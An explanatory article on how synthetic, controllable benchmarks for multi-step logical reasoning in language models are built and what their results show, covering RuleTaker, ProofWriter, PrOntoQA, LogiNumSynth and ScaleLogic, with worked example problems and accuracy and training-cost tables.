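# Controllable synthetic benchmarks for multi-step logical reasoning in language models

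## Reasoning over stated facts and rules

A synthetic benchmark for logical reasoning tests language models on problems generated by a computer program instead of written by people. Each problem describes a small invented world in a few sentences, gives one or more if-then rules, and asks a question whose answer is not stated but follows from the text. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out how many reasoning steps a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can chain together before it makes a mistake. A benchmark is controllable if researchers can set in advance properties of the problems such as the number of steps needed to reach the answer, the amount of irrelevant material and the difficulty of the arithmetic.

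Here is a world of three lines, with a question:

> Dave visits Mira.
>
> Dave's cold is 4.
>
> If one person visits another, the second person's cold is twice the first person's cold plus 1.
>
> *What is Mira's cold?*

The answer is 9. Dave and Mira are entities, the named things in the world. "Cold" is an attribute, a numeric property of an entity; the number has no unit and no meaning outside the problem. "Visits" is a relationship, a link with a direction, so nothing here implies that Mira visits Dave. The first two lines are facts, statements given as true. The third is a rule, whose conclusion holds whenever all its conditions hold. It names no one, so it applies to any pair of people who meet the conditions. The question is the query. The wording about Dave's cold comes from *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a generator of problems that mix rules with arithmetic.

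Three more lines make the world less tidy:

> If a person has a value for cold, that person's hunger is that value minus 3.
>
> Otto's cold is 7.
>
> If a person visits Otto, that person's hunger is 2.
>
> *What is Mira's hunger?*

Forward chaining is a mechanical way to answer. It starts from the stated facts, finds every rule whose conditions those facts satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In this world, the first pass adds that Mira's cold is 9, Dave's hunger is 1 and Otto's hunger is 4. The second pass adds that Mira's hunger is 6, which can be derived only once her cold has a value. A third pass adds nothing, so the procedure stops. The rule about visiting Otto never applies, because nobody visits him.

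Most of that work was unnecessary for the query. The reasoning graph keeps only the necessary steps: the two facts about Dave and the visiting rule give "Mira's cold is 9", and the hunger rule then gives "Mira's hunger is 6". The arrows never form a loop. Depth is the largest number of rule applications on any path from a given fact to the answer, so this query has depth 2, and a query that only asks for a stated fact has depth 0. The two lines about Otto are distractors, which appear in the text but don't help answer the query. Deriving Dave's hunger doesn't help either, though this is less obvious because the conclusion is correct and uses a rule that the answer needs.

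### Why researchers generate the problems

The program that writes a problem has a formal version of its facts and rules, so it can derive the answer by forward chaining. The answer is therefore certain without a human marker, and the same run produces the correct derivation, or gold steps, which researchers can compare with a model's working. This certainty covers only the formal version, and the answer holds for the English problem only if the sentences mean the same as the formulas.

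The second concern is memorisation. Published test questions end up in the training data of new models, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. A generator can produce new questions after the model's training has ended. It can also produce questions that are rare elsewhere. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used a generator in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* because they wanted a very large number of problems that require a long search, and collections of real reasoning problems contain few of those. Their generator gives attributes made-up names such as "zorbi".

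Made-up names also help separate reasoning from background knowledge, since a test that uses true statements partly measures what the model already knows. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) measured this effect with PrOntoQA, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about chains of categories (every cat is a carnivore, carnivores are mammals, Fae is a cat). One version arranges real categories truthfully, another arranges them at random, so that it might state that all mammals are cats, and a third uses invented categories such as "wumpus". InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, did much better on the truthful version than on the other two, and its accuracy on that version did not fall when the chain grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attributed this to the model's background knowledge, which let it skip steps.

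### RuleTaker

The modern form of these benchmarks goes back to Clark, Tafjord and Richardson's *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). They called their trained models RuleTakers, echoing the Advice Taker, a system John McCarthy proposed in 1959 to reason from explicit statements. That older approach required someone to write the knowledge in formal logic. Clark and colleagues left it in English and tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could learn to reach the same conclusions as a logic program. Most earlier synthetic tests required applying no more than one rule. For example, a model might be told that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, then asked what Gertrude is afraid of.

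Each world in RuleTaker contains 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, all drawn at random. Clark and colleagues call these worlds theories. Half of the theories describe people with yes-or-no attributes ("Alan is blue"), and half describe animals that have such attributes and also chase, eat or like one another. Half of the theories of each type include "not" in their facts and rules. In a typical derivation, Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green, so Bob is green.

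For each theory, the program ran forward chaining to completion and recorded every conclusion with its proofs. A statement's depth was that of its shallowest proof. The program discarded theories that contradicted themselves or never reached the required depth. For each depth from 0 to the maximum, it then chose one true statement and made one false statement by negating a conclusion of that depth. It added an equal number of questions based on statements that the theory does not prove. These statements count as false under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the rules cannot establish as false, and the program turned half of them into true questions by adding "not". A theory of maximum depth *d* therefore yields up to 4(*d* + 1) questions, balanced between true and false. The program used simple templates to turn the logic into English.

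Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions this way, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a transformer that had already learned from ordinary English text, on each dataset, keeping the theories for testing separate from those for training. On new questions of the depths it had trained on, every copy scored 99% or better. The more interesting test gave all five copies the same questions, from depth 0 to depth 5:

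| Depth of question | Trained on depth 0 only | Trained up to depth 1 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 | Trained up to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

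The model trained up to depth 3 lost almost no accuracy at depths 4 and 5. BERT, a similar network, scored 95.3% on the whole mixture after the same training. Generalization to deeper problems was the main result, but it was shown for only two levels beyond training, and the accuracy of the model trained up to depth 2 dropped sharply at depth 3.

Clark and colleagues then took provable statements and deleted one sentence at a time from the theory, about 114,000 times in all. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the network's answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. When the proof needed the sentence, the answer should always have changed to false, but it did so only 81% of the time. In the other cases, the network still judged the statement true although it no longer followed from the theory. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network's answers matched those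 of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was "reasoning". *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) later showed that networks trained on this data rely on naive heuristics.

The trained models were also tested, with no further training, on hand-written rules. One set was a textbook logic puzzle about which birds can fly, and four others described electrical circuits of growing complexity. The model trained on all depths scored 97.5% and 100% on two wordings of the bird puzzle and more than 90% on three of the circuits. On the largest circuit it scored 76.7%, while the model trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures involved one kind of false statement that the generator had hardly ever produced. Hand-written problems can therefore reveal gaps in a generated training set that its makers may not have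 noticed.

Changing the wording reduced accuracy more. Clark and colleagues paid people to rephrase the facts and rules in their own words, and the best of the models they had already trained scored 66.6% on the result. A model that also trained on some of the rephrased material reached 98.8%. Some of the difficulty probably came from inaccurate rephrasing. For example, one rephrased theory says that Charlie has "green teeth" where the underlying logic says that Charlie is green, which does not strictly follow.

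*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) required the model to produce a proof as well as a verdict, and counted a proof as correct only if it matched a gold proof exactly. Scoring answers alone would have hidden errors in an earlier system, PRover, which answered 99.3% of depth-5 questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 65.1% of them. ProofWriter gave correct proofs for 86.4% of depth-5 questions and 96.2% of questions across all depths, compared with 87.1% across all depths for PRover. One version of ProofWriter wrote the whole proof at once. The other drew a single conclusion, added it to the text and repeated the process, which is forward chaining with a neural network in place of the rule-matching program. When neither had trained on questions deeper than 3, the first version proved 27.4% of depth-5 statements correctly and the second 87.8%.

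### One setting at a time, or all combinations

Generated problems let an experimenter change one setting while holding the others fixed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) uses this approach to test sixteen open-weight models. In one series of problems, the chain of rules doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128 steps, with no distractors. In another, the chain stays at 4 steps while the number of distractor rules doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128. A drop in accuracy within either series therefore has few possible causes.

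A result usually has more than one possible explanation because of confounds, which are other factors that change along with the one under study. In early versions of their problems, Islam and colleagues labelled the links of the chain A, B, C and so on, so a model could follow the alphabet without reading the rules. They removed this confound by using random labels, but they acknowledge that another remains. Their third series, which contains contradictory statements, also differs from the first two in chain length and correct answer. The answer is always "True" in the first two series and "Indeterminate" in the third, so a model biased towards saying "True" would appear to reason well but be unable to handle contradictions.

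RuleTaker has a similar flaw, in that a question's depth correlates with its correct answer. In the table above, the model trained only on stated facts scored about 10% on the deepest questions, where random guessing would give 50%. It had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it, and most of the deep questions were true.

Changing one setting at a time can also mislead because the effect of one setting may depend on the value of another. A factorial design addresses this by testing every combination of settings. Saparov and He used this design with PrOntoQA, crossing three chain lengths (1, 3 and 5 steps) with two sentence orders and the three kinds of content, and ran 400 problems for each of the 18 combinations. Sentence order mattered little in short chains, but in five-step chains with invented names, accuracy fell to chance when the sentences ran in the reverse order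 of the proof. Varying sentence order only on one-step problems would have missed this effect.

Five settings with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, so testing them all with 400 problems apiece takes more than 400,000 prompts per model. Benchmark designers therefore usually test every combination of only two or three settings and fix the rest, which means their results may not hold at other levels of the fixed settings.

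Another difference from Clark and colleagues is that Saparov and He, like most later researchers, did not train a model. They gave InstructGPT eight solved examples and a new problem, then recorded its answer. A high RuleTaker score means that a network can learn the task from tens of thousands of examples, whereas a high score without training on the task means that a model can already do it. Testing this way also gives the model less chance to learn patterns specific to the problem generator.

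Depth alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports results for eight models on generated true-or-false problems written in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. All eight were close to perfect at shallow depths, and most declined sharply after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate through depth 12 and GPT-5.5 to depth 16, but by depth 22 Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance. Yet most of the models that Islam and colleagues tested, many of them small enough to run on a home computer, stayed near perfect on chains of 128 steps. In a pure chain, there is only one rule to apply at each step, so the solver never has to choose.

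## How a problem is generated, step by step

LogiNumSynth, which Liu and colleagues built at Nanjing University, generates a problem by drawing the names for a world, building a reasoning graph that leads to the answer, adding distractors, and turning everything into English. How often a solver has to choose between rules depends on how the program puts the problem together.

The problem below has every part the program produces. It reuses the names Dave and Mira with new facts and rules. The program does all its calculations on the formal version in the right-hand column, where X[cold] means "X's value for cold" and ∧ means "and".

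| | In English | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Dave visits Mira. | visits(Dave, Mira) |
| Fact | Dave's cold is 4. | is(Dave, cold, 4) |
| Fact | Mira's loud is 7. | is(Mira, loud, 7) |
| Fact | Oren's quick is 2. | is(Oren, quick, 2) |
| R1 | If X visits Y, Y's quick is 3 times X's cold minus 5. | visits(X, Y) → is(Y, quick, 3 × X[cold] − 5) |
| R2 | If X visits Y and X's cold is 4, Y follows X. | visits(X, Y) ∧ is(X, cold, 4) → follows(Y, X) |
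| R3 | If Y follows X, X's loud is the larger of 2 times Y's quick plus 1 and Y's loud. | follows(Y, X) → is(X, loud, max(2 × Y[quick] + 1, Y[loud])) |
| R4 | If X's quick is 2, X's cold is 9. | is(X, quick, 2) → is(X, cold, 9) |
| Query | What is Dave's loud? | is(Dave, loud, ?) |

R1 sets Mira's quick to 3 × 4 − 5 = 7. R2 establishes that Mira follows Dave. R3 then applies with Dave as X and Mira as Y, and Dave's loud is the larger of 2 × 7 + 1 = 15 and 7, so the answer is 15. The derivation uses three rules, but the longest path from a fact to the answer passes through only two of them, so the depth is 2. R4 applies to Oren and does not affect the answer.

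### The formal language

The program writes a relationship fact as r(e1, e2) and an attribute fact as is(e, a, number). A rule's conditions are one or more statements joined by "and", written like facts but with placeholders such as X and Y in place of names. Every placeholder in the conclusion must also appear in the conditions. Otherwise, the program could produce "if X visits Y, Z's cold is 3", which would set everyone's cold to 3 as soon as one person visited another. But a placeholder may appear only in the conditions. One rule from Liu and colleagues sets an attribute of entity 2 if entity 1 "shops" entity 2 and the "operating" of entity 3 is −6. Entity 3 has no link to the other two, so the solver has to search the whole world for anyone whose operating is −6.

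Numeric conditions require an exact match. R2 applies to Dave because his cold is 4, and it would not apply if his cold were 5. The language has no way to write "at least 4". A condition can also test a number that another rule calculates, so the logic can depend on the arithmetic. In one published problem, a rule sets Charlton's "regional" to 2 × 34 + 10 = 78, and a later rule applies only if that value is 78. A solver who calculated 77 by mistake would wrongly conclude that the later rule does not apply.

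The conclusion of a rule is either a relationship or a number for an attribute. An expression of one of four types supplies the number:

- A constant is a fixed number, such as the 9 in R4.
- A retrieval copies an existing value, as in "X's cold is Y's cold".
- A calculation has the form *k* × value + *b*. In R1, *k* is 3 and *b* is −5.
- An aggregation takes two expressions of the simpler types and returns their maximum, minimum, sum or difference. R3 takes the maximum of a calculation and a retrieval.

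An aggregation can't contain another aggregation, so no single rule requires more than two calculations and one operation to combine them.

A rule also needs the values in its expression, although they don't count as conditions. R1 has one condition, that X visits Y, but it can't produce a number until X's cold has a value. R3 also has one condition but needs three statements: who follows whom, Y's quick and Y's loud. A rule with three conditions and a sum of two calculations needs five statements, as in one of the published gold steps. Replacing constants with calculations and aggregations therefore makes the arithmetic harder and gives the solver more statements to find.

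The query always has the form is(e, a, ?) and asks for a number, so a solver who guesses will rarely be right.

### Drawing worlds at random

The simplest way to produce a problem of a given depth is to generate a world at random, work out everything that follows from it, and look for a conclusion at that depth. RuleTaker worked this way, as did *LogiNumBench*, an earlier generator from the same Nanjing group. The code for *LogiNumBench* and a set of ready-made problems were online by January 2025.

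A user of the earlier program specifies the number of entities, attributes, relationships, facts and rules, and the depth. If the random world contains no conclusion at that depth, the program returns a world without a question, and the user's script must rerun it until it succeeds. The documentation warns that some combinations of settings may never succeed, because having few facts and rules limits the number of steps. The group's own settings therefore use larger worlds for deeper problems. Problems of depths 1 to 3 have 4 entities, 6 facts and 6 rules, while problems of depth 6 have 5 entities, 8 facts and 10 rules. If a model does worse at depth 6, the larger world may be part of the reason.

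*LogiNumBench* also treats an attribute with no stated or derived value as 0, and its question is a true-or-false comparison. The worked example in its documentation shows how these two features can together lead to an error. James eats Grace, and Grace eats Gary. If one person eats another, the first person's "considerate" is 7 times the second person's plus 2. No statement gives Gary a value, so his is 0, Grace's is 2 and James's is 16. Another rule gives a cold of 3 to anyone whose considerate is 2. The stored derivation applies this rule to James, whose considerate is 16, and concludes that his cold is 3. This step makes sense only if "is 2" means "is at least 2", which the English sentence doesn't say.

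The question is whether James's cold is less than 17, and the stored answer is "true". If a reader takes the rule literally, nothing sets James's cold, so it stays at 0 and the answer is still "true". A model can therefore get this problem right without using any of the rules, even though the generator counts it as depth 3. In LogiNumSynth, the answer is the number itself, which would distinguish the two readings here because the literal one gives 0 and the other gives 3.

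### Building the graph backwards

LogiNumSynth also avoids searching for a suitable conclusion, because it starts with the question and works backwards, adding whatever the answer needs until the derivation reaches the requested depth.

The program first draws the names. The pools contain 7,944 entities, 1,366 attributes and 976 relationships, all from the Natural Language Toolkit, a widely used software library for processing text. The program avoids putting synonyms into the same world, because a solver might reasonably treat them as one attribute. Otherwise it combines words at random, and the published problems include people with numeric values for "canadian", "withdrawn" and "whole". It then picks one entity and one attribute from the chosen names as the query. In the example problem, it draws the entities Dave, Mira and Oren, the attributes "cold", "loud" and "quick", and the relationships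 "visits" and "follows", and it picks Dave's "loud" attribute as the query.

The query is the first target, at level 0. The program can settle a target in two ways. It can state the target as a fact, or it can create a rule that concludes it, in which case everything the rule needs becomes a new target one level down. The choice follows these instructions:

1. If the target is at the maximum depth, state a fact.
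2. Otherwise, if it is the last target still open, create a rule.
3. Otherwise, choose between a fact and a rule with equal probability.

To create a rule, the program draws the number of conditions, decides whether each is about an attribute or a relationship, and draws the type of conclusion. If the conclusion is a number, it also draws an expression type and the values of *k* and *b*. It then replaces the names with placeholders.

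Suppose the user asks for depth 2. Dave's loud is the only open target, so the program must create a rule, and it draws R3. This produces three targets at level 1: Mira follows Dave, Mira's loud, and Mira's quick. For the first, the program randomly chooses a rule and draws R2, which needs Dave to visit Mira and Dave's cold to be 4. Both targets are at level 2, the maximum, so they become facts. For Mira's loud, the program randomly chooses a fact, with the value 7. Mira's quick is now the last open target, so it must have a rule. The program draws R1, which needs a visit and a value for Dave's cold, both of which are already in the world.

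Once the graph is complete, the program applies the rules forward through it to compute the query's value, 15, which was not chosen in advance.

Instructions 1 and 2 together fix the depth. No path goes below the maximum level, because every target there becomes a fact, and at least one path reaches it, because the last open target always has a rule. With random choices alone, many problems would stop early. For example, with a single target at each level, a graph meant to reach depth 6 would do so only once in 32 attempts on average, because the program would have to choose a rule five times in a row after the first.

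The random choices still affect how many rule applications a problem takes. With R3 at the top, a problem of depth 2 takes two if the program states both that Mira follows Dave and that Mira is loud, three if it derives either one, as in the example, and four if it derives both. The user has no setting for this number.

The published datasets may not follow the procedure exactly. Liu and colleagues print the gold steps of several problems. In one, three rules each apply directly to stated facts, and a fourth combines their conclusions to derive Garey's "mean", so no path passes through more than two rules. This problem has two or three conditions per rule and numbers far above 10, and the only dataset whose settings fit it specifies depths from 4 to 6. The most likely explanation is that the depth setting in the published data counts all the rules in the derivation, here four. The other printed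 problems are consistent with that. The easier ones, with a specified depth of 1 to 3, take two or three steps, and the harder ones take five or six. If this explanation is right, a problem listed at depth 4 may be a chain of four steps or a much flatter graph with four steps in total.

### Checking every addition

Before keeping a new fact or rule, the program uses forward chaining to work out everything that would follow if the statement were added to the world. If the same attribute of the same entity would then have two different values, the program discards the statement and draws another. This guarantees that the query has a single answer.

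For example, the program might draw the rule "if X visits Y, Y's quick is 9" as a distractor. Dave visits Mira, so the rule would make Mira's quick 9, but R1 has already made it 7, so the program rejects the rule. It would accept "if X follows Y, Y's quick is 9", because Mira follows Dave and Dave has no other value for quick.

Some conflicts appear only after several steps of reasoning. No fact in the example world directly contradicts "Oren visits Mira", but R4 gives Oren a cold of 9, so R1 would then make Mira's quick 3 × 9 − 5 = 22. To detect this conflict, the program must recompute all the conclusions, not just compare the new fact with the existing ones. The order of the draws also matters. If the program had drawn the visit before R4, Oren would have had no cold yet, so the program would have accepted the visit and later rejected R4.

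The program separately checks for loops and rejects any rule that makes a conclusion depend on itself. Suppose it had tried to determine Mira's quick with the rule "if X visits Y, Y's quick is X's loud minus 8". Mira's quick would depend on Dave's loud, which depends on Mira's quick through R3. The values 7 and 15 satisfy both rules, so there is no numeric contradiction, but a solver could never derive either value without already knowing the other.

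Recomputing everything after each addition is safe only if the recomputation always ends. Liu and colleagues prove that it does. A round of rule applications can add statements but never remove any, so the set of conclusions either grows or stays the same. It also can't grow forever, because only so many statements are possible. An entity can have at most one value for each attribute, and each relationship either holds or doesn't hold for an ordered pair of entities. With E entities, A attributes and R relationships, the set can contain at most

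E × A + R × E²

statements. For the example this is 3 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 27, and for a world with 10 entities, 15 attributes and 10 relationships it is 1,150. Every round except the last adds at least one statement, so the process must reach a point where another round changes nothing. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In the example, the program starts with four facts and adds that Mira's quick is 7, Mira follows Dave, Dave's loud is 15 and Oren's cold is 9. It stops at eight statements.

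The limit of one value per attribute is essential to the proof. Suppose Dave and Mira visit each other, and a rule says that if X visits Y, Y's cold is X's cold plus 1. If Dave's cold is 4, Mira's is 5, which makes Dave's 6, then Mira's 7, and so on without end. With the limit, the process stops when Dave gets a second value, and the program rejects the statement that caused it.

The proof also relies on the language having no "not". Liu and colleagues describe negation as an extension that others could add. If "not" meant "the rules can't establish this", as it does in RuleTaker, a new fact could invalidate an earlier conclusion and remove it from the set. The program would then need a different procedure or proof.

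The proof covers the recomputation but not the redrawing. The program keeps drawing until a statement passes, and the published algorithm doesn't limit the number of attempts. If a user asked for 40 different facts in the world of Dave, Mira and Oren, which allows only 27, the program would never finish.

### Adding distractors

Once the graph is complete, the program adds random facts and rules until the world reaches the totals the user specified. In the example, this step adds the fact that Oren is quick and the rule R4. The program checks each addition for conflicts in the same way as before. Finally, it turns the formulas into English, using templates whose wording a small language model smooths out.

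Users set the totals, so the distractors are whatever remains after the program has built the graph. One published problem from the easiest dataset uses 2 of its 15 facts, leaving 13 as distractors. Another, from a dataset with deeper problems and more conditions per rule, uses 10 of its 15 facts, leaving 5. A third derivation uses every fact from number 1 to number 18, so the world may have contained no distracting facts. Requiring more reasoning with fixed totals therefore leaves fewer distractors. Liu and colleagues say that their settings control each kind of difficulty independently, but for distractors this is true only if the user also raises the totals.

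Many distractor rules will never apply because their numeric conditions must match exactly. If the facts take values from −100 to 100, a random condition such as "X's cold is 9" has a 1 in 201 chance of matching a given value. A solver can dismiss such a rule after looking up one attribute. R4 is a more demanding distractor than most because its condition holds for Oren, so a solver working forwards would derive a conclusion from it.

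A distractor can also make the problem easier. The check rejects statements that contradict existing conclusions, but it accepts a statement that repeats one. "Mira's quick is 7" would pass, and so would "Mira follows Dave". With both in the text, R3 alone would give Dave's loud, so the problem's depth would fall from 2 to 1, but the generator would still record it as 2.

Alternative routes like this occur in the published data. In the problem about Charlton, the gold derivation has five steps, and the fourth establishes that Astrid "whipsaws" Charlton, because the last rule requires someone to do so. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering, used a stated fact to satisfy the same condition and reached the correct value, 34, in two steps. Liu and colleagues rightly count this as correct. They describe such cases as rare, but they found them by reading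 individual examples and don't report how many problems have a shorter route. RuleTaker avoided the problem by defining a question's depth by its shallowest proof. In LogiNumSynth, the depth is that of the derivation the program happened to build, so it is only an upper limit on the depth a solver needs.

### What a user can set

The full list has eleven settings. The last column shows values that could have produced the problem about Dave and Mira.

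| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Number of named people in the world | 3 |
| Attributes | Number of numeric properties | 3 |
| Relationships | Number of types of link | 2 |
| Facts | Total number of facts, including distractors | 4 |
| Rules | Total number of rules, including distractors | 4 |
| Reasoning depth | Depth, or a range from which the program draws it | 2 |
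| Conditions | Number of conditions per rule, or a range | 1 to 2 |
| Expression weights | Relative frequency of constants, retrievals, calculations and aggregations | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Aggregation weights | Relative frequency of constants, retrievals and calculations inside an aggregation | 0, 1, 1 |
| Operand range | Range for *k*, *b* and the attribute values in facts | −10 to 10 |
| Size | Number of problems in the dataset | 1 |

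The weights work as proportions. Expression weights of 1, 0, 1, 1 make constants, calculations and aggregations equally likely and exclude retrievals.

Liu and colleagues group the first five settings under "world richness", which they divide into scale and density. Entities, attributes and relationships determine the scale, which is how many statements are possible. Facts and rules determine the density, which is how many of those statements the text makes or implies. If a user doubles the number of entities without adding facts, each person has half as many facts on average, and a random rule is less likely to apply to anyone. A solver may therefore have fewer conclusions to sort through, even though the world is larger.

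The user settings don't cover several choices that affect difficulty. The program picks the maximum, minimum, sum or difference with equal probability, so a user can't ask for sums only without changing the code. The algorithm also fixes an even chance between a fact and a rule, so a user can limit how deep a graph goes but has little control over how far it spreads. A user also can't control how closely the distractors resemble the facts and rules needed for the answer.

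## Depth, width and logical operators

Two problems with the same depth setting can take very different amounts of work. Two small reasoning graphs show why:

> Chain: a fact → rule 1 → rule 2 → rule 3 → rule 4 → the answer
>
> Fan: three facts → rules 1, 2 and 3, one fact each → rule 4, which needs all three conclusions → the answer

Each graph takes four steps, where a step is one rule application. The chain has depth 4 and the fan has depth 2. Width is the number of conditions or alternatives in the rules, and each benchmark counts it differently. Every rule in the chain has one condition. Rule 4 in the fan has three, joined by two "and"s, which one benchmark described below counts as a width of 2. A solver needs only the latest result at any point in the chain, but has to keep three results until the last step of the fan.

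The number of steps can grow much faster than depth. If every rule has two conditions, and each condition needs its own rule to establish it, a graph of depth *D* contains 2^*D* − 1 steps, or 7 steps at depth 3 and 1,023 at depth 10.

### The depth a problem really needs

In LogiNumSynth, the intended depth of a problem can exceed the depth a solver needs, because Liu and colleagues' generator rules out contradictions but not alternative derivations. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved a problem about Charlton in two steps instead of five, using a derivation of depth 2 where the gold derivation has depth 4. It skipped the rule that applies only if Charlton's "regional" value is exactly 78, which was the only point where the logic depended on the arithmetic.

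Problems that have a shorter route than their labelled depth make a model look better at deep reasoning than it is. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems that need depth 2 and 40% of those that need depth 4. If a quarter of the problems labelled depth 4 have a depth-2 route, the model will score 52.5% on the whole depth-4 set.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleLogic, a generator that gives each conclusion exactly one derivation, whereas RuleTaker looked for the shallowest proof. Like LogiNumSynth, ScaleLogic works backwards from a conclusion, but every condition it adds uses a fresh predicate, meaning a property that appears nowhere else in the derivations. This prevents an unrelated fact from replacing a derived one.

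This also gives ScaleLogic a simple way to make wrong answers. Each problem lists four candidate statements and asks which one follows from the text. The generator builds a complete derivation for all four, then spoils three of them by corrupting one axiom (a stated fact or rule) in each. It either deletes the axiom or, if the logic includes "not", may reverse one part of it. Here is a version with two candidates:

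> Alice is vabok. If Alice is vabok, Alice is tirel. If Alice is tirel, Alice is nusim.
>
> Alice is pomet. If Alice is dorul, Alice is kefis.
>
> *Which follows: that Alice is nusim, or that Alice is kefis?*

The answer is nusim. The generator has deleted the rule "If Alice is pomet, Alice is dorul", and nothing else in the problem mentions dorul, so there is no other way to reach kefis. In the real problems, the sentences are in random order, with up to five distractor rules mixed in. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from every configuration with Z3, an automated theorem prover, which confirmed all the labels.

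One superficial clue remains when the deleted axiom is the last rule of a derivation, because the wrong candidate may then appear nowhere in the text except in the list of candidates. In a simple chain of depth *D*, this happens to a given wrong candidate with probability 1 in *D* + 1, so it matters for the shallowest problems and hardly at all for deep ones.

### What extra depth costs

ScaleLogic can set the depth and the logic independently. It has five logics, each of which keeps everything in the one before it:

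| Logic | Example of what it adds | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is vabok, Alice is tirel. | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| + Conjunction | If Alice is vabok and pomet, Alice is tirel. | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| + Negation | If Alice is vabok, Alice is not tirel. | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| + Disjunction | If Alice is vabok, Alice is tirel or nusim. | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
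| + Quantification | If anyone is vabok, they are tirel. | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

A disjunction such as "tirel or nusim" establishes neither property, so the generator either adds a statement that rules out one of them or makes both lead to the same conclusion. Quantification adds rules that apply to anyone, which are the only kind of rule in LogiNumSynth. It also adds a second person, so one derivation may have to apply the same rule twice.

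The last two columns come from a training experiment. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They used the version that answers without long working. For each target depth *D*, they trained the model on problems of depths 1 to *D* and counted the updates it needed to solve 90% of new problems from the same mixture. Because the mixture includes shallow problems, a model could reach 90% overall while scoring lower at depth *D*.

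The number of updates *T* closely followed a power law,

*T* = *a* × *D*^γ,

where *a* is a constant for each logic. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the training by 2^γ. For implication only this is 2^1.05, or about 2.1, and the raw counts agree: the model needed 20 updates at depth 24, 40 at depth 48 and 80 at depth 96. With quantification, the factor is 2^2.60, or about 6.1. The model needed 98 updates at depth 8 and 414 at depth 14, where the formula predicts about 420. Quadrupling the depth would cost about 4 times as much training at one end of the table and 37 times as much at the other.

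Over these ranges, the logic mattered more than the depth. Chains of depth 96 took 80 updates, fewer than quantified problems of depth 8, although the chain prompts were about four times as long. This fits Islam and colleagues' finding that small models can follow plain chains of 128 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference between logics. They added empty terms such as "and True" and "or False" to the plain rules, so that the rules contained the same words as the richer logics without the extra reasoning. At depth 24 this raised the number of updates needed from 20 to 25, while real conjunction needed 95. Adding a second person without quantified rules changed the number by at most two. The many updates needed for quantification therefore seem to come from applying and reusing general rules, not from keeping track of more people.

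They also tested whether the order in which they added the operators mattered, which produced a small factorial design. All the problems include conjunction, with or without negation and with or without disjunction:

| Updates needed to reach 90% | Depth 6 | Depth 10 | Depth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| Negation | 11 | 24 | 42 |
| Disjunction | 11 | 27 | 56 |
| Both | 21 | 66 | 145 |

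At depth 14, negation alone adds 10 updates and disjunction alone adds 24, but the two together add 113. This interaction is not visible in the exponent, which rises steadily from one logic to the next. It likely occurs because the solver often has to use a negative statement to eliminate one side of an "or".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law describes the depths they tested and may not hold beyond them. It may not hold exactly within that range either. Under a true power law, each doubling of depth would multiply the training needed by the same factor, but for conjunction the factor was 2.7 from depth 6 to 12, 3.2 from 8 to 16, and 4.0 from 12 to 24. Most of these training counts come from single runs, so some of the variation may be noise. The fitted exponent for conjunction was 1.47 over depths 6 to 14 and 1.67 over the full range.

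The exponent also depends on how the model is trained. For conjunction, it was 1.33 when the depth of the training problems rose gradually, 1.70 when depths were mixed from the start, and 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest problems. This 1.03 spread is larger than the gap between conjunction and either end of the table of logics (0.62 and 0.93), so an exponent reflects both the logic and the training schedule. The five logics ranked in the same order for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose exponents ranged from 0.99 to 2.53.

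Training on a given depth extended the range of depths a model could handle but did not remove the limit. With quantification, the models trained up to depths 12 and 14 fell to random guessing at about three times their training depth.

Wang and colleagues also gave the quantified problems to six larger models with no special training, using 30 problems at each depth from 4 to 32. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, by depth 20. The four reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, lasted to greater depths, but all declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026, was still above chance at depth 32. With 30 problems per depth, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the exact depth at which each model fails is uncertain. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared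 in May 2026, and these depths are not limits for them.

### Growing depth and width separately

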